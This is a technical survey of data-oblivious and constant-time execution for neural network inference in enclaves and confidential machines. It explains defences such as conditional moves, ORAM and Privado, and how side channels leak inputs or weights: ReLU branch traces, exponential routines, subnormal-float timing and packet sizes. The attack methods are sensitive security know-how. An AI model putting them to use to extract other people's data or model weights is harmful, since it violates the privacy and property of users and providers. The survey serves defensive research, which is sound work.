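# Data-oblivious and input-independent execution for neural network inference

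## What does it mean for inference not to depend on its input?

Data-oblivious execution means running a program so that its memory accesses and control flow depend only on public information, such as the size of the input, and never on secret values. The idea comes from cryptography, where the secret is usually a key. In neural network inference, which runs a trained model on new data, the secrets are the input, such as a patient's scan or a prompt to a language model, and whatever the model computes from it, including the answer. Encryption alone does not protect these secrets. Even if a cloud provider runs the model on hardware that keeps the contents of memory unreadable to the provider's own software, the memory addresses the program accesses, the time it takes and the sizes of the messages it sends may all vary with the input.

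*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) applied the cryptographers' remedy, data-oblivious execution, to machine learning on trusted processors. Language models have since made the problem harder, because many of the techniques that make them fast do different work for different inputs.

### Constant-time code

Timing attacks date to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that the duration of modular exponentiation, the core operation of RSA encryption, gives away the private key. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of what programmers have since meant by "constant time", traces the usual defence to a cluster of attack papers from about 2005. Daniel Bernstein's contained the warning that "Using secret data as an array index is a recipe for disaster". The discipline that grew out of this work has three rules:

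1. No branch may depend on a secret.
2. No memory address may depend on a secret.
3. No secret may be an operand of an instruction whose duration varies with its operands. Integer division is the usual offender.

Brumley includes only the rules on branches and addresses in the traditional model, and treats instruction timing as a gap in it. Pornin's *Constant-Time Code* (2025) and slides from the chip designer Arm (2020) include all three.

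A table lookup can leak a secret through the addresses it reads. The AES cipher substitutes bytes using a fixed table, the S-box, with 256 one-byte entries. The table is public, but the position the program reads depends on the key. A processor fetches memory in blocks called cache lines, usually of 64 bytes, and keeps recently used lines in a cache, where they load faster. Another program that shares the cache can often work out from its own loading times which lines the cipher has read. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) put the leak at 2 bits of information about a secret round key if an observer can see which of the S-box's four lines was read, and 6 bits if the observer can resolve single 32-bit words within a line. Observing many encryptions may reveal the whole key.

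A language model's embedding table, which holds a vector of numbers for every word piece in the vocabulary, is far more exposed than the S-box. If each vector has 4,096 two-byte numbers, an entry fills 8 kilobytes, or 128 cache lines. Entries hardly share lines, so a single observation can identify which entry the program read.

The name "constant-time" is misleading. Constant-time code may take longer on one run than on another, because the machine is busy or the message is longer, as long as the variation reveals nothing about a secret. Pornin calls the name technically incorrect, and Intel keeps it only as a legacy term.

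### Obliviousness and public parameters

Obliviousness states a similar aim as a property of the whole program. Let $x$ be the input, let $\mathrm{pub}(x)$ be whatever the scheme openly lets an observer learn about it (its public parameters), and let $\mathrm{Trace}(x)$ be the sequence of observations that the observer collects during the run, covering the addresses of data and of instructions alike. The program is oblivious if, for every two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

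$$\mathrm{pub}(x)=\mathrm{pub}(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Trace}(x)\approx \mathrm{Trace}(x').$$

For a deterministic program, $\approx$ means that the two traces are identical. For a program that makes random choices, the requirement is looser. *OLIVE* (2022), a system for federated learning (in which many parties train one model together), allows a small statistical distance $\delta$ between the two distributions of traces. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026), a system for training very wide networks, requires only that no adversary with bounded computing power can tell the traces apart. Under either definition, someone who knew only $\mathrm{pub}(x)$ could in principle produce a convincing trace, so observing the real one reveals nothing more about $x$.

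The definition does not specify what $\mathrm{pub}(x)$ contains, and that choice determines what the scheme protects. For example, if a prompt's exact length in bytes is public, then "Am I being sued?" and "Is it malignant?", at 16 bytes each, must produce the same trace, but "Am I being fired?", at 17, may produce a different one. If the scheme instead rounds lengths up to the next multiple of 32, a form of bucketing, all three must produce the same trace. Both programs are oblivious, but the second reveals less about the prompt's length and has to process padding to do so.

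Intel's guidance makes the same concession in a password-checking example. A function that compares a guessed password with the real one and stops at the first wrong byte reveals, through its running time, how much of the guess was right. Comparing every byte fixes this, but the running time still reveals the password's length unless the caller pads both buffers to the same size.

Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995), in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, required matching accesses only for two inputs "with the same running time", which makes the running time itself public. More surprisingly, Qu and colleagues treat the number and positions of the non-zero input features as public and hide only the values. If each feature stands for a word in a document, the positions alone would show which words the document contains, so a reader who sees a system described as "oblivious"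 should first check what it treats as public. Qu and colleagues could also hide the number and positions with a front end that processes every feature, zero or not, which adds at most 0.07% to the time per training batch on their workloads.

### Access pattern, running time and schedule

Definitions also differ in how much of a program's behaviour they constrain. *Efficient Oblivious Database Joins* (Krastnikov, Kerschbaum and Stebila, 2020) describes programs that read and write data at the same addresses whatever the input, but may still branch on a secret. The machine code for the two arms of such a branch is stored at different addresses, so an observer who sees which code the processor fetches learns which arm ran. The strictest level in the paper's classification fixes the entire sequence of instructions for each input length, so that the program behaves like a circuit. Full data-obliviousness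 requires both the control flow and the data accesses to be fixed in this way.

An oblivious program can execute the same instructions on the same addresses and still leak information through timing if one of those instructions runs faster on small numbers. The third constant-time rule forbids this. Even constant-time code can vary in total running time, because it takes longer on a longer prompt, and a program that generates text repeats its main loop once for each token in the answer.

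To hide that, a system has to separately fix the overall duration, or the times and sizes of the messages it sends. *SGX-LKL* (2019), a system for running existing applications inside Intel's protected environments, does this for network traffic. Trusted machines exchange encrypted packets at a constant bit rate and fill the gaps with dummy packets, so the traffic looks the same whether or not there is anything to send.

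A fixed schedule does not make the computation oblivious. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) protects a language model service by holding finished tokens at its gateway, so that a reply the server produced quickly from stored work reaches the client as late as one computed from scratch. Anyone watching the server's memory would still see a difference, but Yan and Zhang exclude that observer from their threat model. Qu and colleagues instead hide the access pattern and put timing attacks out of scope.

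### What different observers see

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate a running program so that the host's software cannot read its memory. An enclave, as in Intel SGX, isolates part of a process, while a confidential virtual machine, as in Intel TDX, isolates a whole guest system. NVIDIA GPUs have offered similar protection since the H100. Attestation, a proof rooted in the hardware, lets a remote user check that a genuine TEE is running the expected program.

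The strongest observer is a malicious host, meaning the cloud operator or an intruder who controls the operator's software. The host cannot read the guest's memory, but it manages that memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and can make accesses to a page interrupt the guest. According to *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026), the host of a TDX machine sees which pages the guest touches, when the guest needs new ones, and which disk sectors it reads. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a host that also exploits the cache to see accesses to individual cache lines. The paper assumes the host cannot see the GPU's own memory, because it sits inside the GPU package, so the CPU's work is the main thing to hide on such a server.

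A program without special privileges on the same machine can get a less detailed version of this view. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, consider a desktop application that shares a processor core with a locally hosted language model and uses contention in the core's cache to infer which part of a table the model's software has just read.

Early designs for enclaves hid only the traffic between the enclave and outside memory, because they assumed that nobody could observe accesses inside the enclave. Page and cache attacks showed that this assumption was false. A program is doubly oblivious if its accesses are oblivious both inside and outside the protected environment, a notion that Qu and colleagues trace to a search system called Oblix. *O2N2* (2026), a recent design for similarity search, requires access patterns on both sides of the boundary to be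 computationally indistinguishable for any two inputs of the same size. In a confidential virtual machine, nearly all accesses happen inside the boundary, so the requirement applies mostly to those.

Another customer of the same service sees much less. This observer has an ordinary account and can time the replies to their own requests, measuring the time to first token, which is the delay before the answer begins, and the gaps between later tokens. These timings reveal something about other people only because the service shares resources between customers, for instance by keeping intermediate results from one customer's prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the difference between reused and fresh work is noticeable only when the shared text exceeds a certain length, and that queueing delays hide it on a heavily loaded server.

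A network eavesdropper between the user and the service can see the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets, but not their contents. Most chat services stream an answer as the model produces it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of the user's prompt from the sequence of packet sizes and intervals, even with providers that group several tokens into one packet. Oblivious computation on the server does not protect against this eavesdropper if packet sizes and timing still depend on the text.

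### The basic tools

A conditional move can replace a branch. The program computes both possible results, then selects one with an instruction that either copies a value or leaves the old one in place, depending on a flag. The same instructions run in either case, and according to Intel, the sel­ecting instruction's duration does not depend on its arguments on current x86 processors. Programmers can get the same effect from arithmetic, using the expression $(m \wedge a) \vee (\neg m \wedge b)$ with a mask $m$ that is all ones or all zeros. Both methods require extra work to compute the result that the program discards. Compilers can also reintroduce the branch. When Pornin compiled a masked selection of this kind from a cryptographic library, a recent version of Clang detected the condition encoded in the mask and turned it back into a branch. Intel therefore advises developers to check the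 machine code as well as the source.

A linear scan hides which table entry a program needs, much as a conditional move hides which branch it would have taken. To fetch entry $s$ from a table $T$ of $n$ entries, the program reads $T[0], T[1], \dots, T[n-1]$ in order, and at each step a conditional move keeps the entry if its index equals $s$. *Eliminating Timing Side-channels. A Tutorial* gives the code in a dozen lines and warns that the comparison itself must be constant-time. Every lookup therefore makes the same $n$ reads. A scan reads 256 bytes for the S-box and about a gigabyte per token for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with 8-kilobyte vectors.

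Oblivious RAM (ORAM) avoids reading everything. It stores the items encrypted in a secret random order, mixes real accesses with dummy ones, and moves items around so that a repeated request does not lead to a repeated address. Any two request sequences of the same length then produce indistinguishable sequences of physical accesses. Goldreich and Ostrovsky showed that an ORAM can run any program with a slowdown polylogarithmic in its size, and that a logarithmic slowdown is unavoidable in general. Later designs arrange the store as a tree or a reshuffled array, with very different overheads in practice. Most assume that a small trusted client can privately record where items are. *OLIVE* points out that the host can watch the client's accesses inside an enclave, so the client's own bookkeeping must also be oblivious for the scheme to be safe there.

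Oblivious sorting rearranges data without revealing the order it was in. An ordinary sorting program chooses each comparison based on earlier results, whereas a sorting network fixes the list of comparisons in advance. For four items, one such list is positions (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3). At each pair, the program uses a conditional swap to put the smaller item first. The networks in common use, which go back to Kenneth Batcher, need on the order of $n \log^2 n$ comparisons, compared with $n \log n$ for an ordinary sort. Krastnikov and colleagues use sorting networks to build database joins without ORAM, and ORAMs use oblivious sorting to reshuffle their contents.

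Padding hides a quantity by raising it to a public value, for example by adding extra bytes to a message, dummy entries to a list, or idle time before a reply. The overhead depends on how far the worst case is from the typical one. Joining two database tables with $n$ rows in total can yield on the order of $n^2$ rows, so a join that always pads its output to the maximum takes at least quadratic time, even when few rows match. Krastnikov and colleagues avoid this overhead by letting the output length leak. The usual compromise is bucketing, which pads to one of a few public sizes instead of always padding to the maximum.

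### The path of a request

Suppose a user sends "Am I being sued?" to a language model. The tokenizer, which normally runs on the CPU, turns the text into numbered word pieces, or tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that ranks highest in a fixed merge table, until no adjacent pair is in the table. The user's letters determine which memory addresses the tokenizer looks up and how many rounds of merging it runs. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the model itself, which mostly multiplies matrices and whose code hardly branches.

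Each token number then selects its row in the embedding table. Here the secret is, quite literally, an array index.

In the prefill phase, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. An ordinary dense layer multiplies by every one of its weights in a fixed order, whatever its input values, so its access pattern depends on the length of the prompt and little else. Optimisations can make execution depend on the prompt's content as well. Some systems use activation sparsity, skipping the weights of neurons that are zero for a given token, and Jo and colleagues reconstruct prompts from which weights such a system accesses. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, chosen according to the token. The service may also skip part of the prefill if its KV cache, which stores attention keys and values from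 earlier tokens, already holds the beginning of the prompt, so the first token arrives sooner.

In the decode phase, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it generates the $i$-th token of the answer by computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary given all the text so far, $P(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n+i-1})$, and sampling one. Generation stops when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, so the number of steps depends on the answer's content. The time per token can also vary. With speculative decoding, a fast procedure drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them together, so predictable text is generated faster. With continuous batching, other customers' requests join and leave the running batch between steps, which can change how long each step takes.

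The detokenizer turns each new token number back into text. This is again a table lookup on the CPU, indexed by the model's output. Weiss and colleagues found that the table stays at the same place in memory while the process runs, so looking up a given token accesses the same addresses each time. The service then sends the text to the user, usually at once, in an encrypted packet whose size depends on the number of characters unless the service pads it.

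## How is an ordinary dense network made oblivious inside an enclave?

Of all the steps a request passes through, the dense network is the easiest to make oblivious, because most of its arithmetic already is. A fully connected layer takes inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and computes each output $y_j$ from a row of weights $W$ and a constant $b_j$, called the bias:

$$y_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ji}\,x_i$$

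The program loops over every $i$ and every $j$, and the architecture, which is normally public, fixes both ranges. The access pattern is therefore the same for every input, unless an optimisation skips zero inputs. A convolution, the main operation in image networks, slides a small set of weights across the image, and its access pattern is just as regular. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) puts convolutions at over 90% of the computation in many modern networks.

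The branches sit between the matrix products:

- ReLU, a common activation function, computes $\max(0,x)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Programmers often write it as an `if`.
- Max-pooling shrinks an image layer by keeping only the largest value in each small window, typically 2 by 2. The usual code compares each value with the largest so far and overwrites the old one if the new one is larger.
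- A classifier ends by returning the class with the largest output, and the search for that output branches in the same way. A language model that always picks the likeliest next token runs the same search over its whole vocabulary.

Mean-pooling, which averages the window instead, does the same work for every input. So does batch normalisation, which rescales values by constants fixed during training.

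### Rewriting algorithms by hand

In 2016, Ohrimenko and colleagues wrote oblivious versions of five learning algorithms by hand: support vector machines, matrix factorisation, neural networks, decision trees and k-means clustering. They built these from comparisons and selections that use conditional moves on processor registers. Registers sit inside the processor, so a host that watches memory cannot tell which of two register values the program kept.

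Neural networks suit this approach well because the matrix products can stay as they are, and only the choices between values have to go through the oblivious building blocks. A decision tree is harder to make oblivious because each comparison determines which node the program reads next. According to Grover and colleagues, obliviousness accounted for about 0.3% of the 2016 design's running time for a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

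The manual work was a bigger obstacle than the running time, because a programmer had to find and rewrite every secret-dependent branch in each algorithm. The 2016 design also did not cover pooling layers.

### What ReLU branches reveal

In 2018 it was not yet obvious that a network made mostly of matrix multiplications leaked anything worth hiding. Grover and colleagues tested this on two small image classifiers written in Torch, a deep learning framework. One had four layers and classified MNIST digits. The other, a convolutional network called LeNet, sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR10 into ten classes, such as airplane and horse.

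Torch's ReLU code overwrote a value only if it was at or below zero. If four neurons receive 2.1, −0.4, 0.7 and −1.3, the program skips the assignment for the first and third and performs it for the second and fourth. An observer who can tell the two cases apart can record this as 0101, with 1 marking an assignment, and learn which neurons are active, though not their values. In the LeNet traces, one side of the branch accessed a memory page that the other did not, so even a host that sees only page numbers could record the pattern.

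Grover and colleagues then tested whether an observer could infer the model's answer from the pattern. They collected patterns for inputs whose class they knew and trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to predict the class using only the last one or two ReLU layers. After training on 10,000 inputs, it predicted the class of encrypted inputs with 97% accuracy on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR10. The networks themselves reached 99% and 79%, so an observer who never saw the image could learn its class almost as reliably as the user who sent it. The last layers reveal so much because the network computes its final decision directly from them, and inputs of the same class tend to activate the same neurons.

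These figures are the best case for the observer, because they assume a complete address trace and the classifier had only ten classes to choose from. The classifier also recovers only the class, not the picture. If the model diagnoses disease from a scan, however, knowing the class is enough to learn the patient's diagnosis.

### Privado's automatic rewrite

Grover and colleagues built Privado to remove such branches automatically from a framework's source code. It relies on what they call the assign-or-nothing pattern, in which each secret-dependent branch either assigns a value to a variable or does nothing. Fifteen of the 18 activation functions that Torch offered followed the pattern, as did all three kinds of max-pooling and the final search for the largest output.

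The activation functions contained no nested secret-dependent branches, loops whose length depended on a secret, or memory addresses computed from a secret. Privado therefore needs only conditional moves, not linear scans or ORAM. HardTanh, for example, clips a value to the range from −1 to 1, which takes one conditional move for each limit. The final search tracks both the largest output so far and its position, so each comparison controls two conditional moves.

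Privado finds the branches using taint analysis, which tracks where data can flow through a program. The tool lists the conditional statements in the framework, then marks as tainted the user's input, the weights, the biases and every variable computed from them. A branch whose condition involves a tainted variable may leak, so the tool rewrites it. It leaves branches on public quantities, such as the number of layers or the size of the image, unchanged.

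Simplified to whole numbers, ReLU starts out as one line of C:

```
if (x <= 0) x = 0;
```

After the rewrite, it becomes five machine instructions:

```
mov    eax, x      ; copy x into a register
mov    ebx, 0      ; put the alternative in another register
cmp    eax, ebx    ; compare the two
cmovle eax, ebx    ; if x <= 0, replace the copy with 0
mov    x, eax      ; write the result back in either case
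```

Whether $x$ is 5 or −3, the processor executes the same five instructions, reads $x$ once and writes it once. The last instruction matters as much as the conditional move because it writes to memory every time, whereas the original code writes only if $x$ is at or below zero, which reveals the sign. Both operands of the conditional move are in registers, so that instruction never accesses memory. Actual activations are floating-point numbers, so Privado uses the corresponding floating-point instructions.

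Taint analysis of source code can miss a branch, such as one in hand-written assembly. Grover and colleagues therefore recorded every instruction and memory address while their networks processed all the inputs in their datasets. After the rewrite, they found no differences between the traces. Such a test covers only the networks and inputs used in it.

### The cost of Privado

Grover and colleagues report an average overhead of 17.18% on 11 image networks, but most of that has nothing to do with obliviousness. They timed each network outside the enclave, inside it, and inside it with the conditional moves added. Four of the networks show the range, in seconds per image on one processor core:

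| Network | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Inside, with conditional moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.387 |
| VGG19 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.611 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.51 | 6.19 | 6.207 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.885 |

Enclaves on the test machine could use about 90 MB of protected memory. AlexNet needed 258 MB, so the system kept moving pages in and out of the enclave, which nearly doubled the running time. The networks that fit in protected memory ran faster inside the enclave than outside, because Intel's enclave software included more efficient versions of some standard functions, such as memory allocation. The 17.18% is the average of these gains and losses.

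The conditional moves added only about 1% on average. This is the better estimate of the overhead of making a dense network oblivious, because confidential virtual machines have gigabytes of protected memory and avoid most of the paging.

Privado's guarantee covers addresses and control flow. Grover and colleagues exclude timing from their threat model, including any variation from floating-point instructions whose duration depends on their operands. They also treat the architecture as public, so the host may learn the number of layers and the size of each.

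### Activation functions with hidden branches

Privado leaves two older activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, unchanged:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \tanh(x)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-2x}}-1$$

Grover and colleagues concluded from the formulas that neither function has input-dependent accesses. The formulas contain no conditions, but a program normally computes $e^x$ by calling a library routine, which may branch.

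Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, examined the 32-bit exponential routine that Intel's SGX software supplies to enclaves. Depending on $x$, it can finish in 11 different ways. Floating-point arithmetic explains most of them:

- If $x$ is above about 88.72, $e^x$ exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number. The routine returns early, after 17 instructions.
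- If $x$ is below about −103.97, the result is too small to represent. The routine again returns early, after 18 instructions.
- If $x$ is extremely close to zero, $1+x$ is already accurate enough and the routine skips the rest of the calculation.
- For other values, the routine first reduces $x$ to a smaller range, using different steps for different sizes of $x$.

The routine derives from code Sun Microsystems published in 1993. Its branches save time and handle extreme inputs correctly, which is all most programs need.

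Machine learning frameworks can add their own branches. In TensorFlow Lite's source code, the sigmoid function returns exactly 1 if $x$ is above about 16.6, where the true value rounds to 1. Below −9 it returns $e^x$, which is very close to the sigmoid there. An observer who can distinguish these cases learns roughly how large $x$ was.

Such leaks can expose the model as well as the input. Spielman and colleagues ran small networks in an SGX enclave using TensorFlow Lite Micro, a version of the framework for microcontrollers. The observer controlled the host and could send chosen inputs to the model. By interrupting the enclave after every instruction (single-stepping), the observer could count the instructions in each call to the exponential and tell which case applied. At the border between two cases, the observer knows the exact value that entered the function. That value is a weighted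 sum of the chosen inputs, so each such observation gives one equation in the secret weights.

In a network that predicted insurance costs, the equations were enough to recover all 1,200 weights and biases of the first layer. The average error was below 1% after about 20 queries per parameter, though the estimates of a few weights were much less accurate. The first layer of the second network, which used sigmoid, was also recoverable. The observer could recover only partial information about deeper layers, because it cannot feed arbitrary values into them. Scaling or clipping the inputs before they reach the network would also hinder the method.

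Spielman and colleagues then surveyed how common frameworks implement four functions on a CPU. One of them, softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the table, "safe" means that they found no input-dependent access pattern. The math library in brackets supplies some of the basic functions. Intel's SGX software includes tlibc, and most Linux systems include glibc.

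| Framework | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro (tlibc), compiler optimisation off | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro (tlibc), optimised for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro (glibc), optimised for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite (glibc) | safe | leaks | safe | safe |
| TensorFlow (glibc) | safe | safe | safe | safe |
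| PyTorch (glibc) | safe | not offered | leaks | safe with AVX |

Spielman and colleagues mark TensorFlow's exponential as safe, but that entry is doubtful because they also report that it calls glibc's routine directly, and they describe that routine as highly input-dependent.

Most of the safe entries are safe because the code was optimized for speed. Fast mathematical libraries use vector instructions such as Intel's AVX, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Branching separately for each number would slow this down, so the libraries avoid it. PyTorch's softmax is safe for this reason, but only if the library detects that the processor supports AVX. Inside an SGX enclave, the program usually has to get this information from the untrusted host. A malicious host could falsely report that AVX is unavailable, and the library would then fall back on a version that leaks.

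Whether ReLU in TensorFlow Lite Micro leaks information about its input can depend on the compiler settings. The code calls a standard function that returns the larger of two numbers. GCC compiled this to a conditional move when optimising for size, but to a conditional jump with optimisation off. A developer who turned off optimisation for debugging would therefore reintroduce the leak without changing the source code.

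Even the optimised version may not be fully oblivious. In the machine code that Spielman and colleagues print, the conditional move selects the address of one of the two numbers, and the calling code presumably then reads from that address. An observer who sees only which pages are accessed would usually miss the difference, but one who sees cache lines might detect which number was read if the two lay in different lines. Privado avoids the problem by loading both values into registers before choosing one.

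The survey undermines Privado's reasoning about sigmoid, since sigmoid leaks in both PyTorch and TensorFlow Lite Micro. It does not test tanh separately, but tanh also depends on the exponential, so it is only as safe as the exponential routine it calls. Spielman and colleagues did not test Privado itself. The identical traces that Grover and colleagues recorded are weak evidence about either function, because their networks were image classifiers of a kind that normally uses ReLU.

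An exponential without branches is possible. The program can first clip $x$ to a range such as −87 to 88 using conditional moves, and then write

$$e^x = 2^k \cdot e^r, \qquad k=\mathrm{round}(x/\ln 2), \quad r = x-k\ln 2.$$

Since $r$ lies between about −0.35 and 0.35, a polynomial of fixed length approximates $e^r$ well for every input. Multiplying by $2^k$ only requires placing $k$ in the exponent bits of a floating-point number. This routine is much more important for language models than it was for Privado's image classifiers, because language models compute a softmax in every attention layer and many use activation functions, such as GELU, that rely on an exponential or tanh.

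### Transforming the whole program

A tailored rewrite protects only the branches that someone has found. The alternative is to transform the entire program so that an observer cannot tell which part is running. A secret-dependent branch in a routine that computes exponentials is then harmless, as long as the transformation covers that routine too.

In 2019, Ahmad, Joe and colleagues, in *OBFUSCURO*, described a compiler and runtime library that do this for SGX enclaves. Their aim was more ambitious than Privado's: they wanted to hide the program itself, for example a company's secret algorithm for analysing DNA. The transformed program runs as follows:

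1. The compiler cuts the code into blocks of 64 bytes, the size of a cache line. The runtime library stores the blocks in one ORAM and the program's data in another.
2. To run a block, the library fetches it from the ORAM and copies it to a fixed 64-byte area. All of the original program's code therefore runs from the same place.
3. Each block accesses data exactly once, at a fixed point in the block and through the second ORAM. A block that needs no data makes a dummy access.
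4. At the end of the block, the program jumps back to the library, which fetches the next one.
5. When the real work is done, dummy blocks continue to run until the total reaches a preset number. Only then does the program return its result.

The library uses conditional moves to scan its record of block locations, which keeps this bookkeeping oblivious. Step 5 also addresses overall running time, which Privado does not. When Ahmad and colleagues set the total to 30,000 blocks, the running times of quite different test programs largely overlapped.

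The transformed programs ran on average 83 times slower than ordinary enclave code. The 51-fold slowdown given in the paper's introduction is a simulated figure for a faster version that keeps part of the ORAM in large vector registers, which SGX processors did not yet have. Encryption with the OpenSSL library ran 16 to 57 times slower.

Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues (2025) showed in *OBELIX* that Obfuscuro's blocks are distinguishable after all. The blocks have equal lengths in bytes but contain different numbers of instructions, which a host can count by single-stepping the enclave. Their system, Obelix, divides every block into the same sequence of slots, with loads and stores always in the same positions. Each slot holds instructions from only one class. Wichelmann and colleagues formed the classes by timing each instruction up to a million times. Additions, multiplications and moves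 were indistinguishable in practice, but division had a different timing, so it has its own class.

Obelix also hides changes in encrypted memory. Several TEEs encrypt deterministically, so the same contents at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. The versions of AMD SEV that Wichelmann and colleagues examined let the host read this ciphertext. The host cannot decrypt it but can see whether a write changed the contents.

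Constant-time code is particularly exposed to this, and the ReLU rewrite above shows why. The rewritten code always writes $x$ back to memory. If $x$ was positive, the write leaves the ciphertext unchanged, but if $x$ was negative, zero replaces it and the ciphertext changes. Encryption typically works on 16-byte units, which hold four 32-bit activations, so the host could learn whether any of the four was negative. Privado ran on SGX, which does not let the host's software read the ciphertext. The same code might leak on a confidential virtual machine that lets the host read it.

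Obelix prevents this by making every write produce fresh ciphertext. In each 16-byte unit of the data store, 8 bytes hold data and 8 hold a counter that increases with every write, so a ciphertext cannot repeat at that address until after $2^{64}$ writes. This doubles the memory needed for the data. Code has to stay executable, so Obelix instead moves the area where blocks run, using a different address each time.

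Obelix uses linear scans instead of Obfuscuro's tree-shaped ORAM. A tree normally needs far fewer accesses than a scan, but making its bookkeeping oblivious adds many extra ones. Wichelmann and colleagues estimate that a tree is only worthwhile above about 1,900 blocks, and it was never worthwhile in their tests.

The resulting slowdowns are much larger than Obfuscuro's published figures. With all protections on, a small matrix multiplication took 708 times as long as the unprotected version, and AES encryption took 1,607 times as long. Across all test programs, the slowdown ranged from 171 times for a small modular exponentiation to 88,852 times for an elliptic-curve key exchange. Ciphertext protection added little to the slowdown of the matrix multiplication, which was 660 times without it. These figures are not directly comparable with Obfuscuro's, because Ahmad and colleagues used different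 hardware and programs. When Wichelmann and colleagues imitated Obfuscuro's method of constructing blocks in their own system, the matrix multiplication slowed down by 703 times.

| System | Hides which code runs | Hides instruction counts | Hides ciphertext changes | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privado | no | yes, for the branches it rewrites | no | about 1% beyond the enclave's own cost |
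| Obfuscuro | yes, except from single-stepping | no | no | 83 times on average |
| Obelix | yes | yes | yes | 171 to 88,852 times |

For a dense network with a public architecture, most of the extra work of fetching each weight obliviously is unnecessary, because the order in which a matrix multiplication reads its weights is not secret. ResNet-50 took 6.19 seconds per image inside Privado's enclave, and the conditional moves added 0.017 seconds. With a 708-fold slowdown, the same image would take about 73 minutes, and probably longer, since linear scans take more time as the data grows.

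General transformation makes more sense if the program itself is secret, or if it is small and runs rarely. Wichelmann and colleagues give the example of a licence check on a user's computer. A tailored network can address the leaks that Privado missed, and do so with less overhead, by using a branch-free exponential and, on hardware that exposes ciphertext, by refreshing the ciphertext of its activations. The weights do not need refreshing because they do not change during inference.

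## Does an oblivious program also take the same time on real CPUs and GPUs?

Not always. If the $i$-th instruction takes $c_i$ clock cycles and the processor's clock runs at frequency $f$, the running time is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{1}{f}\sum_i c_i.$$

Obliviousness fixes the list of instructions in the sum, but the data can still change the other quantities. Some instructions take more cycles for certain operands, which changes $c_i$. Some values also make the chip draw more power, and a chip close to its power limit lowers its clock frequency $f$. Privado's guarantee did not cover either effect.

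### Slow arithmetic on very small numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The smallest positive number that a 32-bit float can hold at full precision is about $1.18\times10^{-38}$. Subnormal numbers lie between that and zero. They go down to about $1.4\times10^{-45}$ and have fewer digits of precision the smaller they are. They exist so that subtracting two unequal numbers never gives zero. Because they are rare, many processors have no fast circuit for them and fall back on a slower internal routine.

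*On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (Andrysco, Kohlbrenner et al., 2015) reports that an Intel Core i7 took 4 cycles to multiply two normal numbers and over 200 if one of them was subnormal. The slowdown also occurs if only the result is subnormal, as in $10^{-20}\times10^{-20}=10^{-40}$.

The researchers used this timing difference to read the pixels of other websites through the Firefox browser. A malicious page could apply an image filter to another site's content, though it could not see the result. The filter multiplied each pixel by weights of $10^{-42}$. Black pixels have the value zero, so their products were zero and fast to compute, while white pixels gave slow subnormal products. The time Firefox took to draw the page therefore revealed the colour, although no branch or address depended on it. According to the researchers' page *Benchmarking Tools*, later versions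 of the attack also worked in Chrome and Safari until all three browsers fixed the problem.

The Firefox filter was a small convolution, and the same effect can expose a network's weights. Gongye, Fei and Wahl (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*, measured 10 cycles for a normal multiplication on an Intel i7-7700 and 124 for most that involved a subnormal. An observer who chooses the inputs can find the value at which the product with a hidden weight becomes subnormal, and use it to work out the weight's magnitude. Gongye and colleagues recovered all the parameters of a small MNIST classifier in under an hour, assuming the observer could time each layer precisely. Their copy matched the original's accuracy of 96.04%.

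*Enhancing and Evaluating Neural Network Extraction Through Floating Point Timing Side Channels* (Vipat, 2023) made this kind of extraction more efficient. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) extended it to networks whose weights take only two values, recovering all the weights of a single neuron and part of the input layer.

None of these attacks on networks recovered another user's input. They work because the observer chooses one factor of a multiplication and learns the other. In Firefox, the malicious page chose the weights and learned the pixel. An ordinary customer of an inference service chooses inputs, and so can learn only about weights. But the supplier of an untrusted model chooses the weights, and might be able to learn a user's input in the same way.

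Subnormals can also arise without anyone introducing them deliberately. A softmax exponentiates each score minus the largest score, so a score 90 below the largest gives $e^{-90}\approx 8\times10^{-40}$, which is subnormal in 32-bit single precision. In 16-bit half precision, numbers become subnormal below about 0.00006, and ordinary activations can easily be that small. Whether subnormals slow the program down depends on the processor.

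The usual remedy is to switch subnormals off. Intel-compatible processors have a flush-to-zero flag, which replaces subnormal results with zero, and a denormals-are-zero flag, which does the same for operands. Setting both flags removed the slowdown on every processor Andrysco and colleagues tested, except in code that uses the older x87 instructions, which the flags don't affect. Switching subnormals off loses a little accuracy, which matters less for a neural network than for scientific software.

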